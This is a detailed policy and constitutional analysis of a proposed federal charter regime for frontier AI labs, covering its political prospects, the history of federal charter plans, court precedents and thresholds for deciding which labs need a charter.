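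Khan's comparison supports federal approval, though not necessarily a charter. Of the companies on her list, only the banks get federal corporate charters. Drug makers are ordinary companies that need approval for each drug, and nuclear operators need licences for their reactors. Someone who accepts her argument could support a licence for powerful models without regulating the labs' boards.

Some arguments against federal AI oversight would also apply to the charter. Townhall's *Ro Khanna Says You Can't Trust Tech Billionaires* (2026), a conservative opinion piece about another Democrat's call for oversight, argues that the largest labs would dictate the rules because they have the most money, lawyers and lobbyists. It prefers the accord that President Trump signed with AI executives in September 2026, under which the leading firms will be "grading each other's homework", as Elon Musk put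 it.

The objection only partly fits Jayapal's framework. She would forbid several of the largest companies from keeping their present form, a rule they would be unlikely to choose for themselves. But she would also require every small competitor to have a charter, and the costs of applying, certifying and testing would be hardest on companies with few staff. A weakness of the accord is that the competitors grading each other would all benefit from an easy test.

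Industry groups object to a different feature of the framework, which, like other Democratic proposals, would let states adopt stricter AI protections than the federal ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, called for a consistent national standard at the same December 1 conference. He warned that conflicting state requirements are particularly costly for small businesses. A uniform national rule is perhaps the main thing AI companies could gain from a federal law, and because Jayapal does not offer one, they have little reason to bargain with her.

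### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

The framework was still not a bill on November 28. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so Jayapal would gain little by introducing one before the next Congress begins under Democratic control on January 3, 2027 (date from Saxena (2026), *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*).

The elections helped Jayapal considerably. When she released the framework, Republicans controlled both chambers, and Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump had publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry. Democrats have since won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Jayapal sits on the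 House Judiciary Committee, where her party will now set the agenda.

Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Trump will be president until January 2029 and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

Democrats are not united behind a charter, either. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on the core of a future law. Its list of leading proposals includes federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, but not a charter. Some lawmakers also want a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders, who once proposed federal charters for large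 companies in general, now wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

Jayapal's framework faces a further problem in Congress because it covers antitrust, labour, taxes, copyright and product safety, which belong to several committees. A special panel on AI could handle them together, and Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled one out in October. But Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Without one, each committee could take the part it liked and drop the charter.

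In 2021 Jayapal introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. The bill had Republican support and the Judiciary Committee approved it, but the full House never voted on it, even though Democrats held both chambers and the presidency. Her charter framework is much more demanding, and the current president is much less likely to sign it.

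### Federal charter plans since 1787

Proposals for federal charters date back to the Constitutional Convention, where James Madison suggested letting Congress grant them when the national interest required a company and the states could not act. Rufus King of Massachusetts warned that the states would quarrel over a national bank, and George Mason of Virginia feared monopolies. The delegates voted only on charters for canals and rejected even those, which began a long dispute over whether Congress had the power anyway.

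Later plans were meant to control companies that already existed. By 1900, many of the largest had incorporated in New Jersey, which let one corporation buy the shares of others. Theodore Roosevelt repeatedly asked Congress for federal licensing or incorporation of large interstate businesses. In 1910, William Howard Taft sent Congress a plan that would have let companies choose to incorporate federally.

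Simmons examines three more recent plans. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader published one with Mark Green and Joel Seligman in 1976. Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Accountable Capitalism Act in 2018, and Sanders included a charter in the platform for his second presidential campaign.

| Plan | Who must hold a charter | Who grants it | What it demands | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
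| Madison's motion, 1787 | Nobody, but Congress could create companies | Congress | No fixed terms | The Convention rejected a version limited to canals, by eight states to three |
| About twenty bills, 1903–1914 | Large companies trading across state lines, though Taft's plan was voluntary | Usually a federal official or agency | Mostly public accounts and limits on overvalued shares or on owning other companies | None passed |
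| Nader plan, 1976 | About 700 companies with over $250 million in sales or 10,000 employees | A federal agency | A full-time board independent of management, more disclosure and rights for employees | It never became law |
| Accountable Capitalism Act, 2018 | Companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue | A new office in the Department of Commerce | Directors consider workers, customers and communities, and employees elect at least 40% of the board | The bill died without a committee vote |
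| Sanders plan, 2019 | Companies with over $100 million in annual revenue | A new bureau in the Department of Commerce | Workers elect 45% of the board and gradually receive at least 20% of the shares | It remained a campaign proposal |

Jayapal's framework has most in common with Warren's bill. Both put workers' representatives on boards and let the government revoke a charter. Warren's revocation process was more cautious. A state attorney general would first petition the federal office, which would have to find repeated and egregious illegal conduct. Revocation would then take effect a year later, giving the company time to ask Congress to save it. If a lab had lost control of its agents, the authority would need some way to stop dangerous work during that year, even if the delay might be reasonable for a bank or a supermarket chain.

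### Why none of them passed

Simmons describes three common arguments against federal charters: powerful groups, especially corporate managers, will fight them; their costs may exceed their benefits; and the existing system works well enough that replacing it is an unnecessary risk.

The first argument explains much of the history. A general charter law threatens every large company, including those that have done nothing to anger the public, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone else. States that earn money from incorporation also have reason to resist. Timing mattered too in the most recent cases, since Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and the White House when Warren introduced her bill, and Sanders did not win the nomination.

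Congress has also usually had easier options than federal charters. Simmons places charters on a scale with licences, a federal corporate code, piecemeal laws about boards and pay, and regulation of how companies treat workers or the environment, all of which he considers more politically feasible. Legislators who wanted to respond to public anger could pick one of these without rewriting the law that governs every large company's relations with its shareholders.

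### Which parts became law separately

Simmons finds that parts of failed charter plans have often succeeded as "à la carte" reforms. In the clearest case, Congress ended a decade of argument over federal incorporation in 1914 by creating the FTC, which could investigate companies and demand reports from them. The Clayton Act of the same year restricted mergers and stopped competing companies from sharing directors.

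The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 then required companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their finances, one of the main things the earlier charter bills had sought. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have independent audit committees. In 2010, Congress gave shareholders an advisory vote on executives' pay. These last two laws do some of what Nader wanted without a federal charter, though they came about mainly because of the scandals and the financial crisis, not because of him.

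Sarbanes-Oxley is also a useful model for Jayapal's quarterly certifications. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify each quarterly and annual report, including that they have set up internal controls and evaluated whether these work. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for an executive to plead ignorance of what the company's agents were doing.

Simmons also sees charter plans as a bargaining tool, because the threat of a federal charter can make companies more willing to accept milder rules. Jayapal's framework might work this way even if it never gets a vote. An executive who faces a possible break-up may find independent testing and a shutdown mechanism tolerable, and both ideas already have support in Congress. The board seats, the ownership rules and the ten-year renewal, which make the framework a charter, are the parts most likely to be dropped in such a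 bargain.

### Whether AI is a different case

A charter for frontier labs would cover only the handful of companies that train the most advanced models. Nader's plan applied to about 700 companies, and Warren's and Sanders's plans would have reached companies in every industry. A charter limited to frontier labs would leave almost all of American corporate law alone, so the argument about upheaval is much weaker against it. The labs are very rich and could lobby hard, but they would have fewer allies because most large companies would have no reason to oppose the law.

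Jayapal gives up this advantage by covering every AI company, which makes her plan broad like the ones that failed. Her ownership rules add Amazon, Google and other large technology companies to the plan's opponents, and her vague definition may worry many businesses that only use AI.

The danger is also more specific than it was in 1910 or 1976, when reformers worried about corporate power in general. Some of the warnings about AI come from the people who run the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, the Associated Press reports. Many AI leaders said this autumn that governments could play a crucial role in supervising development. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Few industries have given Congress such an opportunity to act, although the executives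 have so far signed only a voluntary accord.

But a specific danger can also call for a specific rule. If the fear is that a model will escape human control, Congress can require tests and containment directly. A charter is worth the extra burden only if a lab's ownership, purpose or board would otherwise lead it to evade or undermine those rules. Madison's successors mostly argued that corporate structure caused the harms they saw. Jayapal makes the same claim when she blames market structures and profit motives for AI's risks, but her framework does little to demonstrate it.

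Simmons opposes general federal charters but allows three exceptions: when state benefit-corporation laws have become a tested blueprint, when a company accepts a charter in return for a bailout or other major government support, and when it accepts one to avoid severe penalties. None of them quite fits AI yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted the public benefit corporation form, but courts have hardly tested the duties it imposes on companies this large. The third exception could apply if OpenAI wanted to settle the lawsuits several states have brought against it, though a settlement would bind only OpenAI.

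Congress has never seriously considered a short charter law aimed at a few frontier labs, so the record since 1787 is a poor guide to how one would fare. The record is much more useful for judging Jayapal's framework, because it suggests that Congress would probably remove the charter provision before passing the rest.

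## Congress's power to charter companies and its limits

If Congress kept the charter provision, an AI company would almost certainly challenge it in court. Drafts often conflate two questions: whether Congress can create a company, and whether it can stop a company that Delaware created from developing AI without a federal charter. The Supreme Court settled in 1819 that Congress can create companies. To make the charter mandatory, Congress also needs the power to ban unchartered AI development, which comes from a different part of the Constitution.

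### McCulloch v. Maryland

The Constitution does not list chartering companies among Congress's powers. Congress nevertheless chartered a national bank in 1791 and a second in 1816. Maryland then taxed all banks it had not chartered, requiring them to print their notes on stamped paper from the state or pay $15,000 a year. James McCulloch, cashier of the Second Bank's Baltimore branch, did neither and lost in Maryland's courts.

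Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for McCulloch. In the opinion, which Justia reprints, he agreed that the federal government has only the powers the Constitution grants. But he reasoned that these include taxing, borrowing, regulating commerce and waging war, and that a government with such large tasks must be able to choose the means of carrying them out. The Constitution does not list the means or rule out those it does not mention.

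In McCulloch v. Maryland, according to the Open Casebook text of the case, Maryland objected that creating a corporation was an act of sovereignty, which Congress could not use merely as a means to other ends. Marshall answered that governments create corporations only to accomplish something else. Congress can therefore charter a company whenever that is an appropriate way to use one of its listed powers and the Constitution does not forbid it. Congress, not the courts, judges how necessary the company is.

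### Osborn and the Bank's public purpose

Ohio taxed the Bank anyway, and state officials seized the money from one of its branches. In *Osborn v. Bank of the United States* (1824), Marshall ruled against the officials. Ohio argued that the Bank was a private business. Marshall conceded that a merely private company would have to pay the tax, but held that Congress had created the Bank for national purposes and that its private lending supported those purposes.

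A drafter should therefore write a federal purpose into the law, such as protecting national security or interstate commerce from dangerous models. In *Osborn*, the Supreme Court also allowed the Bank of the United States to sue in federal court because its charter was a federal law. Congress has since limited that rule to companies in which the federal government owns more than half the shares, so a bill must specify which courts will hear disputes over an AI charter.

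### Tully's argument for an independent power

*The Unenumerated Power* (Tully, 2025) argues that chartering is a power of its own, like coining money or taxing, rather than a means of using other powers. Tully says the framers left the word "corporation" out of the Constitution because hostility to monopolies could have prevented ratification, not because they rejected the power. James Madison called the First Bank of the United States unconstitutional in 1791, but the House passed the bill by 39 votes to 19, and as president he signed the Second Bank's charter. Congress has continued to charter companies, including the Union Pacific Railroad and Amtrak.

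The main difficulty is Marshall's statement in *McCulloch* that creating a corporation is not "a great substantive and independent power" like making war or regulating commerce (National Constitution Center, *McCulloch v. Maryland*). Tully reads the case, together with *Osborn* and *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), as setting rules for a power that already existed. Her history is persuasive about what the framers expected but hard to reconcile with Marshall's statement.

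Simmons takes the more usual view that Congress can charter companies and override Delaware's corporate law under the Commerce Clause. The Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress choose the means of carrying out its listed powers. A drafter should rely on these two clauses and use Tully's theory only as a fallback. Her theory would matter most if the Supreme Court sharply narrowed the commerce power. It would help less with existing labs, because she leaves open when the federal government can take over a company that already exists.

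### Banning AI development without a charter

If Congress made federal charters optional, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their Delaware charters and operate as before. To make the federal charter mandatory, Congress would have to prohibit frontier development without one. That prohibition would regulate business activity and would rest on the commerce power, whether the charter replaced state incorporation or added a federal permission to it.

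Congress's power to regulate commerce is very broad. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. Frontier labs are a much easier case, since they sell their models in every state and buy chips from abroad. A university that trained a powerful model and gave it away would have a better argument that Congress could not regulate it. It could cite *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not economic activity. But the university would probably still lose, because free models compete with paid ones.

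Congress has also used this power to reshape companies. A 1935 law required the holding companies that controlled much of the country's electricity and gas supply to register with the SEC and break up their sprawling groups. The Supreme Court upheld it in *North American Co. v. SEC* (1946). This is a closer precedent for Rep. Jayapal's ownership rules than the Bank of the United States is.

Under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) and earlier cases, Congress cannot order a state to pass or enforce a law. This is a problem for Frazier's earlier plan to make states enforce minimum charter terms. Congress could get much the same result by banning frontier work at any lab whose state charter lacked those terms.

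Replacing a state charter with a federal one carries an extra risk. In *Hopkins Federal Savings & Loan Association v. Cleary* (1935), the Court held that Congress could not let state-chartered savings associations switch to federal charters over Wisconsin's objection. The Court has since read Congress's powers much more broadly and might decide the case differently today, but Delaware would still have good reason to cite it. A federal permission that left the state charter in place would avoid the issue.

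### Takings claims

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. This does not prevent Congress from restructuring a company, but it could make doing so very expensive. Compensating Anthropic for a loss of 1% of its $1.5 trillion value at listing would cost $15 billion.

When a rule reduces the value of property without seizing it, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. New duties for directors or an independent safety officer would probably not count as a taking. An order to sell a business is more serious, but the owner keeps the proceeds, and the Court rejected a takings claim against the break-ups in *North American*. Amazon would have a stronger claim if it had to sell its cloud business within a few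 months, because buyers would know it had to sell and could offer less.

Requiring a company to hand over shares is even riskier. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that requiring farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop was a taking, even though they could have avoided the requirement by selling their grapes for other uses. Congress would face a similar argument if it required a lab to give stock to the government or to the lab's workers in exchange for a charter.

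Congress should also reserve the right to change a charter after granting it. In *Dartmouth College*, the Court treated a college's charter as a contract and stopped New Hampshire from rewriting it. The Contract Clause, which the Court applied, binds only the states, but a company could still argue that Congress had promised it fixed terms. Congress had reserved the right to change the Union Pacific's charter, and the Court relied on that reservation when it upheld new financial duties for the railroad in the *Sinking-Fund Cases* (1879).

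### First Amendment claims

A lab would probably argue that its code and its models' answers are speech. On that view, requiring approval before release is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it is published, which courts rarely allow.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel struck down export licensing for encryption code on First Amendment grounds, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that code is speech but that Congress can regulate what it does when it runs. That distinction helps a safety law, because a test of whether a model can break into computers concerns the model's function, whereas a ban on models that criticise the government would concern their message. In 2025, early in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal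 judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

Ownership rules have a fairly good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and still unanimously upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The government's main reason was to keep Americans' data from China, a reason unrelated to what people posted. Congress would need a similarly specific reason for separating a lab from a search engine or social network.

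When courts do accept licensing of speech, they usually require clear standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. A vote in Congress on each large company, as Jayapal proposes, offers none of these. Approval by an agency with a written test and a deadline would be much easier to defend in court.

Charter terms that dictate what a company or its models must say are the most vulnerable to free-speech challenges. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the SEC could not force companies to make certain disclosures. Tully suggests that Congress could write into federal charters some substantive rules that agencies cannot impose on state-chartered companies. Congress may be able to do this if companies are free to refuse the charter. But the government generally cannot make people give up free speech in return for a benefit, and a lab that needs a charter to stay in business cannot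 realistically refuse one.

### Delegating the decisions

Congress can let an agency decide who gets a charter if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This has been an easy test to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for failing it only in 1935, and it has accepted standards as loose as the "public interest". It rejected another challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), by six votes to three.

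The law should still specify any power it gives the chartering authority to refuse charters, order break-ups or close a lab, and the findings that must come first. In a June 2026 case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Justice Neil Gorsuch again questioned how much power Congress hands to agencies, as the Consumer Finance Monitor's *The Supreme Court Opinions in Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook* (2026) notes. The Court also expects clear authorisation before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political importance, a rule it applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Private testers, such as the certified nonprofits in Jayapal's framework, can advise the authority, but its own officials should make the decisions.

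Congress also cannot bypass the normal process for passing laws. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) ended the legislative veto, which let one chamber cancel an agency's decision. A charter that needs Congress's approval therefore needs a vote in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so one president could hold up a lab's charter for years.

### Appointing officials and company directors

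The heads of a chartering authority would be officers of the United States, so the president would have to nominate them and the Senate would have to confirm them. Congress can let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint lower-ranking officers, but it cannot choose any officers itself, as the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The members of Jayapal's council of state attorneys general could advise the authority without federal appointments, but would probably need such appointments if the council could block a charter.

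It is less clear whether these rules cover directors whom the government places on a lab's board. The president named five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and Tully reads *Osborn* as holding that the Bank's agents were not necessarily officers. A director who only votes on company business probably isn't an officer either, but one who could order a shutdown with the force of federal law probably would be. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring certain expertise on the board and letting the company choose the directors.

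### The president's power to remove members

Until 2026, Congress could try to shield a commission from presidential control by letting the president fire its members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that option for most regulators. President Trump had fired two Democratic members of the FTC without giving any of the reasons the law required. On June 29, the Supreme Court upheld the firings 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected such commissioners.

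The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. In its view, writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing on the government's behalf are all uses of that power. A chartering authority would presumably do all three, so the president could fire its members for refusing a charter to a company he favoured. That would expose every decision to political pressure.

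The Supreme Court made an exception the same day for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a five-to-four majority found the removal protection for the Fed's governors constitutional because it continues the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which presidents did not control. Columbia law professor Lev Menand has questioned the comparison because those were banks, whereas much of the Federal Reserve Board's work is regulating banks.

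An AI authority could not easily qualify for this exception. Its work has no comparable history, and the majority tied the exception to monetary policy. The majority also said it was not endorsing extra regulatory powers for the Federal Reserve that have little to do with monetary policy, so Congress could not safely give the Federal Reserve the job of chartering AI labs. Making the authority itself a chartered corporation would not help, because its power over other companies would still be executive.

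Later events support a broad reading of *Slaughter*. On October 19, the Court declined to hear a fired National Labor Relations Board member's case, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026). That left in place a ruling that Congress cannot protect the board's members from removal.

Congress still has some ways to restrain a president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes. On a commission split three to two between the parties, a four-vote rule would require support from both. But a president could leave the authority unable to act by firing two members, and labs without a charter would have to wait for one. The *Slaughter* decision also left open whether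 Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, such as a chief inspector.

### When a chartered lab becomes part of the government

A federal charter does not by itself make a company part of the government. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that the United States Olympic Committee, which has a federal charter, was a private body. Control of the board matters much more. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, partly because the government had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

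Amtrak refused to display an artist's billboard in New York's Penn Station because it was political. The artist, Michael Lebron, claimed that Amtrak had violated his right to free speech, which restricts only the government. Amtrak replied that Congress had declared that it was not a government agency. The Court held that Congress's declaration could not remove constitutional duties. A corporation is part of the government for these purposes if the government creates it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. The president appointed six of Amtrak's nine directors.

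If courts treated a chartered lab as part of the government, users could challenge suspended accounts or blocked requests in court as government censorship. Scanning conversations for signs of a planned attack could count as a government search. In 2015 the Supreme Court also treated Amtrak as governmental when applying the Constitution's rules on the separation of powers. If courts extended that to a lab, its directors might need federal appointments and the president might be able to fire them, which could give the president control of a company the charter was meant to make accountable.

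The surest way to avoid this is to keep the government from choosing most of the board. Jayapal's framework reserves three seats without specifying who fills them. If the government filled them, its appointees would be a majority on a board of five but not on a board of seven. A general law open to any qualifying lab would also be safer than a special charter for each lab.

Some risk would remain, because *Lebron* does not rule out other ways a company could be treated as part of the government. Tully reads *Osborn* as holding that private ownership did not exempt the Second Bank from constitutional law, even though the government owned only a fifth of it. If a charter dictated which users a lab had to ban, a court could also treat those bans as government acts, no matter who sat on the board.

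## Choosing which companies need a charter and converting existing ones

A chartering law could let labs decide whether to apply, or it could ban frontier work without a charter. Congress has tried both approaches with banks. Laws of 1863 and 1864 offered a federal charter to any bank that wanted one, but most state banks kept their state charters. In 1865 Congress put a 10% tax on paper notes issued by state banks, and most of those banks soon switched to federal charters. State banks later recovered by relying on deposits, which Congress had not taxed.

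Most AI labs would probably decline an optional charter unless it came with something valuable. A mandatory charter would probably encourage companies to arrange their business so that they don't legally need one.

### What an optional charter would have to offer

A lab that volunteered for a charter would accept outside control over its board and purpose while its competitors did not. The most attractive compensation would be relief from state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association estimates that preempting those laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, but it shows how much the industry wants preemption.

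Congress has become less willing to offer labs preemption of state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main frontier AI bills would preempt stronger state laws. Congress could instead offer chartered labs a cap on damages, but that would weaken one of their reasons to be careful. It could also reserve sensitive government contracts for them. That might persuade a lab that sells to the Pentagon, but Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and could do without those contracts.

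An optional charter would also tend to attract the labs that need it least. A company that already has independent directors and strict safety rules would have to change little to meet the terms, while one whose founder wants few constraints would find them too restrictive and stay incorporated in Delaware.

### Hanley's case for a mandatory charter

In *Pass Corporate Chartering Power to Washington*, Hanley, an analyst at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, argues that every company in national commerce should need federal authorisation, probably from the Federal Trade Commission, as well as a state charter. He reasons that no state can be strict on its own because companies can leave. When Ohio was about to revoke Standard Oil's charter, the company reincorporated in New Jersey in 1899 and continued operating until the federal government broke it up in 1911. New Jersey earned so much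 from such companies that it paid off its debts and abolished its property tax. After New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, Delaware took its place.

Companies still reincorporate in other states. Elon Musk moved SpaceX's and Tesla's incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down his Tesla pay package. A state that imposed demanding terms on frontier labs would probably lose them the same way.

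Hanley's argument on this point is a strong reason to make a charter mandatory rather than optional, but it does not show that every national company needs one. A lab could still avoid a federal requirement by moving its work abroad or staying below whatever threshold Congress chose.

### What should trigger the requirement

**Valuation** is easy to understand but has little to do with danger. It reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it can double or halve while the company's models stay the same. A private lab could also delay crossing a valuation threshold by borrowing or issuing notes that convert into shares later, because neither requires investors to agree on a price for the company.

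**AI revenue** is auditable, but a model can be dangerous before it brings in any. A lab earns nothing from a model it trains and uses only internally, and the Hugging Face attack involved experimental models. AI revenue is also hard to isolate at a company such as Google, which uses AI to improve search and sells advertisements next to the results.

**Development spending** comes earlier and is closer to the activity that Congress wants to supervise. The main difficulty is accounting. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill to oversee frontier developers that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, counts money spent on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company books it. But the same chips can train a model in March and answer customers' questions in April, and the definition has no rule for dividing their cost.

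**Training compute**, the number of operations used to train a model, is the usual test in state and federal proposals, and the common threshold is 10^26. Suppose a lab has 20,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold in about 116 days. At $2 an hour for each chip, the run costs about $110 million. A lab can therefore reach the threshold while spending a small fraction of what would make it a large company.

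A lab can estimate a training run's compute in advance, so the authority could require a charter before training begins. But better algorithms keep producing more capable models from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. The FRONTIER Act handles this badly because it requires the regulator to consider algorithmic efficiency but allows it only to raise the thresholds, when better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

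**Tested capability**, such as whether a model can break into well-defended networks, is the trigger most directly tied to the danger. It cannot be the only trigger, because a charter should govern how a lab trains a model, and nobody can test a model before it exists. A lab might also avoid running a test that would bring it under the law.

### Three thresholds applied to six labs

The three rules below come from, or closely resemble, existing proposals. The $1 billion valuation threshold is in Rep. Jayapal's framework, according to Broadband Breakfast, but there it determines who approves a charter rather than who needs one. The $500 million revenue threshold is in California's SB 53, which includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates (companies under the same control). The third rule is the highest tier of the FRONTIER Act, which covers companies that, together with their affiliates,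 had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months (about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion a year). Trahan is revising the bill and had not released the new text by November 29, so these numbers may change.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter at $17 billion. Alphabet reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, and Meta about $201 billion. None of the four publishes its development spending as the bill defines it, but each has almost certainly spent more than $10 billion on development in three years.

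The sixth lab is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product and had raised about $3 billion.

| Lab | $1 billion valuation | $500 million annual revenue | $5 billion revenue and $10 billion development over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
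| Google DeepMind | Yes, if Alphabet's value counts | Yes, with Alphabet | Yes, with Alphabet |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, with SpaceX; doubtful alone | Yes, with SpaceX; probably not alone |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes | No | No |

xAI's results depend on SpaceX. Bloomberg reported that xAI had revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, a rate of less than $500 million a year, though it may have grown a lot since. Reuters put SpaceX's revenue for that year at $15 billion to $16 billion.

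The FRONTIER Act's wording may not count SpaceX and xAI together. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Securities rules use a similar phrase but also cover direct control. SpaceX, as xAI's managing member, probably owns it directly. A court would probably read the bill as covering direct control too, but a lab with a lot at stake could argue that it doesn't. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove that argument.

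Safe Superintelligence illustrates a larger problem with both valuation and revenue thresholds. Jayapal's valuation threshold covers it, but would also cover any start-up that reached the same valuation and fell under a broad definition of an AI company. Both revenue rules miss it, and would still miss it if it spent $20 billion on a dangerous model without selling anything. The federal bill's June draft was even weaker. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The July bill dropped that floor for its lowest tier but kept it for the middle one.

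Anthropic's own proposal avoids the problem by letting a company qualify through either revenue or spending. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The design is sound, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules that also bind its rivals. A chartering law could drop the revenue test and require a charter for any company that trains models above the compute threshold and spends more than $1 billion a year on development.

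### A lab inside a larger company

If Google DeepMind needs a charter, Congress must decide whether to charter the lab or Alphabet. Chartering Alphabet would put YouTube and Google Maps under a board that Congress designed for AI safety. Chartering only the lab would leave Alphabet as its sole shareholder, able to replace any director who delayed a profitable release.

Jayapal would avoid the choice by breaking up such groups, according to her answer about Amazon, which Saxena reported. Banking law offers a milder solution. A bank's charter belongs to the bank, but the Federal Reserve also supervises the company that owns it, and federal law limits deals between the two. An AI law could likewise require the lab to be a separate, federally chartered subsidiary and limit its parent's power to remove the lab's directors or overrule its safety decisions.

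The law should require the chartered subsidiary to own the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) and employ the people who decide what to train. If Alphabet kept the weights, employed the researchers and owned the data centres, the subsidiary's board would have nothing to govern. The subsidiary could still rent computing power from its parent, under a contract that let it shut down a training run.

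### Foreign labs and open-weight models

Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal would require a charter from every AI company that does business in the United States, which, read literally, includes foreign companies. Congress can set conditions for selling to Americans, but it has no practical way to redesign the board of DeepSeek in China or Mistral in France.

A foreign lab could set up an American subsidiary to hold the charter. The subsidiary's directors could refuse to release a model in the United States and could answer the authority's questions, but they could not stop the parent from training a dangerous model at home. Congress could make American sales conditional on inspections of the parent. It did something similar in 2020, when it voted to bar companies from American stock exchanges if their home governments kept blocking inspections of their auditors. The subsidiary should face the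 same safety terms as American labs, or an American lab could escape most of its charter by moving its headquarters abroad.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate by charter because anyone can download the weights. A charter can govern an American developer's decision to release a model, but revoking the charter afterwards would not remove copies already downloaded. The authority would therefore need to review the model before release. A foreign developer with no office, customers or property in the United States could ignore this requirement. Congress could forbid American cloud companies from hosting unapproved models, which would make them harder to use at scale, but people could still download the weights from foreign websites.

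The law must also avoid covering everyone who adapts a published model. The FRONTIER Act counts compute from the original training run plus any later fine-tuning by the developer, so on one reading a start-up that spent $5,000 fine-tuning a very large open model would become a frontier developer. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI have a better rule. A company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

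### Small labs with dangerous models

A small team can sometimes get much of a large model's ability by training a cheaper model on the large model's answers, a method called distillation. The team might build a model that is good at finding security flaws while using far fewer than 10^26 operations and spending far less than $1 billion.

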